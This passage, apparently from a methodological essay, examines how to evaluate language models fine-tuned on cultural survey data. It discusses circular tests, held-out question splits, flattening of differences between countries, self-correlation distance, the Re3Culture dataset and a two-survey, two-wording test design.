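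After training, the average F1 score of the basic version of Llama 3.1-8B rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but the score of the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions fell from about 30 to 28. Training reduced the share of invalid replies, such as nonsense or answers that ignored the instructions, from 20.1% to 14.7% in the basic model and from 21.2% to 10.8% in the other. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to follow instructions but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values. The instruction-trained model's results support this, because it gave more usable answers and still scored lower.

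To measure whether each version did best on its own culture, they used a score called C-DIST:

C-DIST = average over cultures of (F1 of the culture's own version ÷ F1 of the best version)

A score of 1 means that no other version beat a culture's own. The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.76, so a culture's own version was on average 24% worse than whichever version did best. Chance alone would produce some shortfall, since the best of ten versions is partly the luckiest, but 24% is a large shortfall.

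High C-DIST scores are harder to interpret, because the score would also be 1 if all ten versions behaved identically, even though training would have taught them nothing about the differences between cultures. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.92 might therefore mean that its versions matched their cultures well, or just that they were very similar to each other.

These experiments weaken CultureLLM's defence but don't refute it, because the F1 scores are low for tasks that mostly have two possible answers, and small open models may use the training data less well than GPT-3.5 did. But the original study has no comparable test of whether each culture's own answers matter, so practice in giving clear answers could have produced most of the 8.1% gain.

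### What a circular test can still show

A poor result on a circular test is informative, because the model failed despite having help. The detailed prompt gave Mexico's answers to the ten questions to Llama, and the model ended up slightly further from Mexico than with no prompt. Describing a country's values evidently isn't enough to make this model act on them in dilemmas. The dilemmas may be partly responsible, since a Mexican who gave those ten answers might not choose the matching options either.

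Circular tests can also compare models that were given the same survey answers. CultureSPA still beat the untrained model when both had the same five real answers in the prompt. Those answers alone can't explain the difference, although CultureSPA may have been better at using them.

Some findings about a tuned model, including two from Dang, Kieu and Masud, would hold even if the survey had recorded India's values wrongly. When they steered models along one axis of the map, the models also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis for every unit of intended movement. Steering also reduced general knowledge. Gemma's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% under one form of steering with the detailed prompt.

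## Testing with questions and answers from outside the seed set

Researchers can avoid the crudest forms of circularity by keeping some survey questions out of both the seeds and the training data, and testing a model only on those. The meaning of a good score then depends on how closely the held-out questions resemble the ones the model has already seen, and questions in the same survey are often very similar.

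### Why a random split is too easy

The World Values Survey groups many of its questions. In one group, people rate how justifiable homosexuality, abortion, divorce and other things are on a ten-point scale. In another, they say how much confidence they have in the government, universities and other institutions. People who accept one thing in the first group tend to accept the others. Jindřich Libovický, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, plotted the correlations between Americans' answers to 143 questions, and the groups appear as blocks of closely related answers.

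Suppose a researcher holds out a fifth of all questions at random. If a held-out question belongs to a group of six related questions, there is a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) that at least one of the other five is in the training data. If countries' averages on divorce and homosexuality correlate at 0.9, the divorce answers alone account for 81% of the variation between countries on homosexuality. A model could then do well on homosexuality by repeating what it learned about divorce. Even the lookup program from the previous section might do well, by using divorce as the nearest stored question.

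Holding out a whole construct, such as every question about sexual morality or every question about confidence in institutions, is a harder test than a random split. Deciding where a construct ends takes some judgement, but the public survey data can help. For each held-out question, a researcher can calculate its correlation with every training question and report the highest one. A random split is still fine for filling gaps in a survey where most questions have already been asked, but it gives little evidence of how a model handles topics it hasn't seen.

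### Which held-out questions improve

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models to answer as individual respondents from twelve countries. The study uses 21 questions from wave 7, 15 for training and six for testing:

| Group | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Importance of friends, religion and God; making one's parents proud; divorce | Importance of family; men as political leaders; homosexuality; wife-beating |
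| Social trust | Trust in family, neighbours and people one knows | Confidence in churches, mosques or temples |
| Political | Position from left to right | Confidence in the government |
| Economic | Happiness, health, control over one's life, life satisfaction, household finances, income equality | None |

The economic group, which is mostly about well-being, supplies six training questions and no test questions, so the results can't show whether training on other topics helps there. The values group has the opposite problem, because several of its test questions have close relatives in the training data. Ziaei's results for each question show how much this matters. The table gives the share of respondents whose exact answer Qwen 3.5 9B predicted, before and after training with direct preference optimisation:

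| Test question | Training question from the same list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is wife-beating justifiable? | Divorce | 18.5% | 62.8% |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Divorce | 9.9% | 47.6% |
| Confidence in the government | None | 32.6% | 37.3% |
| Confidence in churches, mosques or temples | None | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| Men as political leaders | Making one's parents proud | 31.9% | 32.8% |
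| Importance of family | Friends, religion | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 53.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from the two questions that share a list and a scale with divorce. Accuracy on the other four rose by about two points on average. One of these, on male leaders, shares a list and a scale with the question about making one's parents proud, so a shared list doesn't guarantee a gain. The model may have learned mainly that many people answer 1 on the divorce scale, and not much about sexual morality, since its 9.9% on homosexuality was no better than picking one of ten options at random. Someone who saw only the overall figures would probably conclude that survey training carries over to new questions in general.

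The prompts also contained information about the test answers. Each one described a respondent in about 60 words, including how traditional the person was and how much he or she valued self-expression. The survey calculates the self-expression score from answers to several questions, including two of the test questions, on male political leaders and homosexuality. Ziaei found that knowing a person's level on this score improves a simple guess by 7.0 points on the leaders question and 1.7 points on the homosexuality question. Removing both questions didn't change the order of the main models, but researchers who describe respondents with summary scores should first check which questions went into them.

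The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, reached 57.9% after survey training. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%, and giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%. The 63.2% is slightly inflated because it takes the most common answers from the test data.

### Holding out topics, countries and a whole survey

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used a stricter split. They trained models to predict what share of a country's respondents chose each option. The model reads a question and the name of a country, and a program takes the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the human shares:

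loss = Σ P(human) × log(P(human) ÷ P(model))

The training data cover 150 questions and 46 countries. Cao and colleagues kept 35 questions on religion and ethics for validation and 61 on politics for testing. They also held out eight African countries and eleven with medium GDP, although Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups. The question split follows the order of the questionnaire, so it doesn't completely separate constructs. For example, a model trained on questions about confidence in the government is then tested on questions about the political system.

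The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's similarity to the human shares, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with one picked at random.

| Test | Before training | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Known questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
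| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Pew questions, ten training countries | 0.617 | Not reported | 0.767 |
| Pew questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.613 | Not reported | 0.755 |

Moving from known questions to new ones worsens the model's score by about 0.10, and moving on to Pew's Global Attitudes surveys worsens it by another 0.01 to 0.03. New countries seem to be much easier for the model than new questions. The effect of a new country alone is unclear, because the paper has no score for known questions in the training countries.

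Scores on new questions are still well above those before training, but little of the gain depends on which country the prompt names. In the African countries, similarity on new questions rose by 0.194, and 0.162 of that remained when the prompt named a random country. The paper reports an average loss of 16.7% across seven models from naming the wrong country, but its own results imply about 3%.

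Most of the remaining gain may come from learning to spread the probabilities. Chat models often put nearly all their probability on one option, which describes any population badly. The base version of Llama 3, which has no chat training, scored 0.749 to 0.770 on the new questions before survey training, and the training added only 0.01 to 0.02. On known questions in new countries, it added 0.09 to 0.10. Training the base model on real answers to 150 questions from 46 countries therefore helped a lot with those questions but barely helped with the new ones, which were about politics.

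Three models based on Qwen don't fit this pattern. By the same measure, they usually did slightly better on new questions than on known ones in the held-out countries. By the Wasserstein distance, they did worse on the new questions in all six comparisons. The Wasserstein distance is better suited to graded answers, but the disagreement is a reason to use more than one measure.

Cao and colleagues also tried a lookup program, which finds the most similar training question and country and returns the recorded shares. It scored 0.52 to 0.54 on known questions and less than 0.39 on new ones. These scores look too low. A related baseline, the average of all training countries' answers to the same question, scored only about 0.51 on known questions, while the trained model scored about 0.83 when given the wrong country. Neither method has useful information about the country, so the two should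 score about the same. The baselines probably contain an error, so it is unclear how much a language model improves on simple lookup here.

### What survey training does to differences between countries

A model can become more accurate on average while its answers become too uniform. Ziaei measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers within each country by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model's simulated respondents in a country differ from one another as much as the real ones do. For Tulu, survey training lowered the average ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. It fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the five Western countries and from 0.49 to 0.33 in the other seven, including Nigeria, where it ended at 0.11.

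Most of the loss came earlier, from general instruction training that had nothing to do with the survey. The base model behind Tulu had a ratio of about 1.2 in both groups of countries, and this training cut it to 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Part of the shortfall below 1 is unavoidable, because the model gave one fixed answer to each description, while real people who fit the same description disagree. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor of average answers would reach about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below the estimates for those countries, so the model's answers there did not reflect even the differences that the descriptions contained.

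These ratios measure disagreement within countries, but the study's subtitle refers to cross-cultural variance. The clearest evidence about differences between countries comes from the question on whether wife-beating is justifiable. After survey training, Tulu answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in eleven countries, although the real average was 3.44 out of 10 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. Survey training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did the same without it, and two versions of Qwen trained on the same survey questions gave answers that varied at least as much as people's.

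*Aligned but Flattened* compares countries more directly. It takes pairs of simulated people from different countries and measures how far apart their answers are on average, from 0 for identical answers to 100. Real respondents scored 37.9. Six small models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training on the survey and below 11 afterwards, even though their agreement with the survey improved. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" for every simulated person, while the most common human answer was "trust somewhat".

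Part of the human score of 37.9 comes from ordinary disagreement within countries. If every country split 50/50 on a yes-or-no question, two people from different countries would disagree half the time, and the score would be 50 even though the countries didn't differ. A model that gave each country's most common answer would therefore score too low even if it got every country right. But this can't explain the most extreme result, a score of 0.5 from one version of Gemma 2, which is only possible if the model gave almost everybody the same answers. The test used new respondents but apparently the same 31 questions as the training, so the models lost differences between countries even on familiar questions. Whether the loss would be larger on held-out questions is unknown.

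### Whether a model's answers fit together

Matching each question separately is not enough either, because people's opinions are related. Take two questions that Libovický mentions as likely to go together: whether religion should play a stronger role in society, and whether mothers of young children should stay at home. In the following invented example, half of each group agrees with each statement:

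| Group of 100 | Agree with both | Religion only | Mothers only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

An answer key with percentages gives both models full marks. But Model A's answers have no relation to each other, and Model B has only two kinds of person in it. The self-correlation distance, which Libovický introduced, detects both errors. It compares the table of correlations between all pairs of questions for people with the same table for the model:

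distance = √(Σ (correlation in the model − correlation among people)²)

Each pair appears twice in such a table, so Model A's distance is √(2 × 0.6²), or 0.85, and Model B's is √(2 × 0.4²), or 0.57. The published distances are evidently rescaled to allow for the number of questions, so they aren't comparable with these.

Libovický asked four small models all 143 questions in one conversation, repeated this many times, and treated each conversation as one respondent. Mistral came closest to Americans' average answers when it explained its reasoning first. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, not much more than the 0.017 between Americans and Czechs. But its answers were too strongly related to one another, like Model B's: its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between the six countries in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

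The study also reports the overall strength of each country's correlations on the same scale. A model whose answers were unrelated to each other would lie at most 1.66 from the United States and 1.11 from Germany. Mistral's distance from Germany was 1.68, so its pattern of opinions was further from Germany's than uncorrelated answers would be. For the same reason, a low distance isn't always a good result. Llama 3 came within the human range in a few cases, such as 0.93 from China, but its correlations were weak in that setup, and China's are weak too.

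Part of the excess may come from the procedure. The models could see their earlier answers and weren't told to answer as different people, so random variation early in a conversation could shape the rest of it. Still, the measure usefully supplements a held-out test, because a model can't pass it by memorizing national percentages. The 143 questions form 10,153 pairs, and published tables probably include few of their correlations. The measure requires individual answers, which researchers have for the original questions but not for variants with inherited answers.

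### Collecting fresh answers

These tests all depend on answers people gave years ago to questions in the survey's own wording. Re3Culture, the dataset that *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* presented in October 2026, contains new answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Local firms recruited at least 150 people in each country, checking several signs of belonging to the culture, such as nationality, main language and length of residence, and seeking a mix of ages, sexes, and regions or ethnic groups.

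After the questionnaires on general values, each participant chose a topic and wrote three to five principles about how people should behave, such as caring for one's parents. The participant then picked a concrete question and rated how important it was in the culture, how distinctive the culture's answer would be, and how likely the situation was to occur. If any rating was below 4, the participant had to choose another question. Finally, the participant ranked the values that mattered, wrote a reply and listed responses that would be inappropriate. Participants did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

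This provides human answers to the situations themselves, which answers inherited from a survey can't. It also shows how well people's general values predict their priorities in particular cases. The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked in a situation and checked whether the person's questionnaire put them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had to translate the participants' values into Schwartz's ten categories, and its mistakes would push the figure towards 50%. But the order also changed with the topic. Conformity mattered more than self-direction in questions about law and rights, while self-direction mattered about three times as much as conformity in questions about personal life choices. Scenario answer keys based on people's general values would often be wrong.

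When a model answers "as a person from Japan", it might describe what Japanese people want or what they think others expect of them. Survey-based answer keys leave this unclear, but the study's two perspectives separate them. Participants' answers differed between the two, and the language models' answers were closer to the expectations in nearly every culture.

Re3Culture isn't an ordinary answer key, however, because it has about 1,500 situated responses per culture and participants chose their own questions. Even if the responses for one culture covered only 100 questions, there would be an average of 15 for each, too few to estimate what share of Koreans, for example, would give a certain answer. The participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded many older and rural people.

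The questions aren't fully independent of earlier pipelines either. Some candidates came from CAReDiO, the synthetic dataset discussed in the previous section, and others from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.2 screened them, and a candidate was kept only if language models role-playing different cultures gave different answers. If Koreans and Americans would disagree on a question but the models gave the same answer for both, no Korean participant would ever see it.

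### Two wordings and two surveys

A researcher can combine these ideas in a fairly simple test of a model trained on survey questions. The model answers questions from the survey that supplied the seeds and from an independent one, such as Pew's, both in their original wording and as paraphrases. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity the untrained model gets 60 out of 100 in all four conditions.

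| Model | Seed survey, original | Seed survey, variant | Independent survey, original | Independent survey, variant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Starting point |
| A | 80 | 62 | 61 | 60 | Memorised answers, tied to the exact wording |
| B | 80 | 78 | 61 | 60 | Memorised answers that survive rewording |
| C | 72 | 62 | 71 | 61 | Sensitivity to wording |
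| D | 72 | 71 | 70 | 69 | Transfer to new questions |

A test that used only the seed survey would rank Model B first, although Model B is nearly useless on other questions. Models A and C both do badly on variants of the seed questions, but for different reasons, and the independent survey distinguishes them. One way to measure the difference is to take each model's loss from rewording in the seed survey and subtract its loss from rewording in the independent survey. The result is (80 − 62) − (61 − 60) = 17 for Model A, which suggests that it memorised the wording, and zero for Model C.

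Cao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern when the trained Llama 3 is tested again with the answer options shuffled. On questions the model had trained on, similarity fell by 0.061 in the African countries and 0.075 in the medium-GDP ones. On new questions it fell by 0.022 and 0.023. As they say, the loss is small, at least compared with the gain from training. But it is about three times as large on the trained questions, which suggests that the model partly memorized which letter went with which share. This is only weak evidence, because scores on the trained questions were higher and so had more room to fall.

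Model C's pattern could also arise if the generator changed the meaning of the questions, because a model that understood the new meaning would score lower against the inherited answers. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need people to answer the variants, as the 65 Vietnamese respondents did with the dilemmas. If people's answers shift in the same way as the model's, the inherited answers are wrong for the variants.

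The highest score a model could reasonably reach is also lower on the independent survey, because the two surveys sometimes disagree. Indonesian trust differed by 48 points between Pew and the World Values Survey, so a model that reproduced one survey perfectly would look badly wrong on the other. To estimate how high a good model could reasonably score, researchers can take the questions that are nearly the same in both surveys and score one survey's answers against the other's, as if they were a model's predictions. They should then leave those questions out of the main comparison, since they are close to paraphrases of the seeds.

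With 50 questions per survey and the variances from the earlier example, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a difference between the two surveys must be at least about ten points to be clearly more than chance. Comparisons between wordings, or with the untrained model, are more precise because they use the same questions.

Even a model with Model D's scores might have learned less about culture than those scores suggest. Pew and the World Values Survey both ask about religion, democracy and trust, and both mostly offer a few graded options. A model that has learned how people use such scales will improve in every cell. As a control, researchers could train a second model on the same questions with the answers randomly swapped between countries. It would get the same practice with the format but no correct information about any country, so only gains beyond this model's would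 count as cultural knowledge. Pew's results are also online, so they may already have been in a model's pretraining data.

Fresh, unpublished answers avoid that problem, but they cost money. Re3Culture paid about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks. At those rates, having 300 people in each of four countries spend half an hour answering 50 variants (600 hours in total) would cost between $9,000 and $17,100, and each percentage would still have a margin of error of nearly six points. By comparison, CultureLLM's nine models cost about $6 each to train. Paying for answers to only a random sample of the variants would be cheaper and would at least show how far off the inherited answers are on average.
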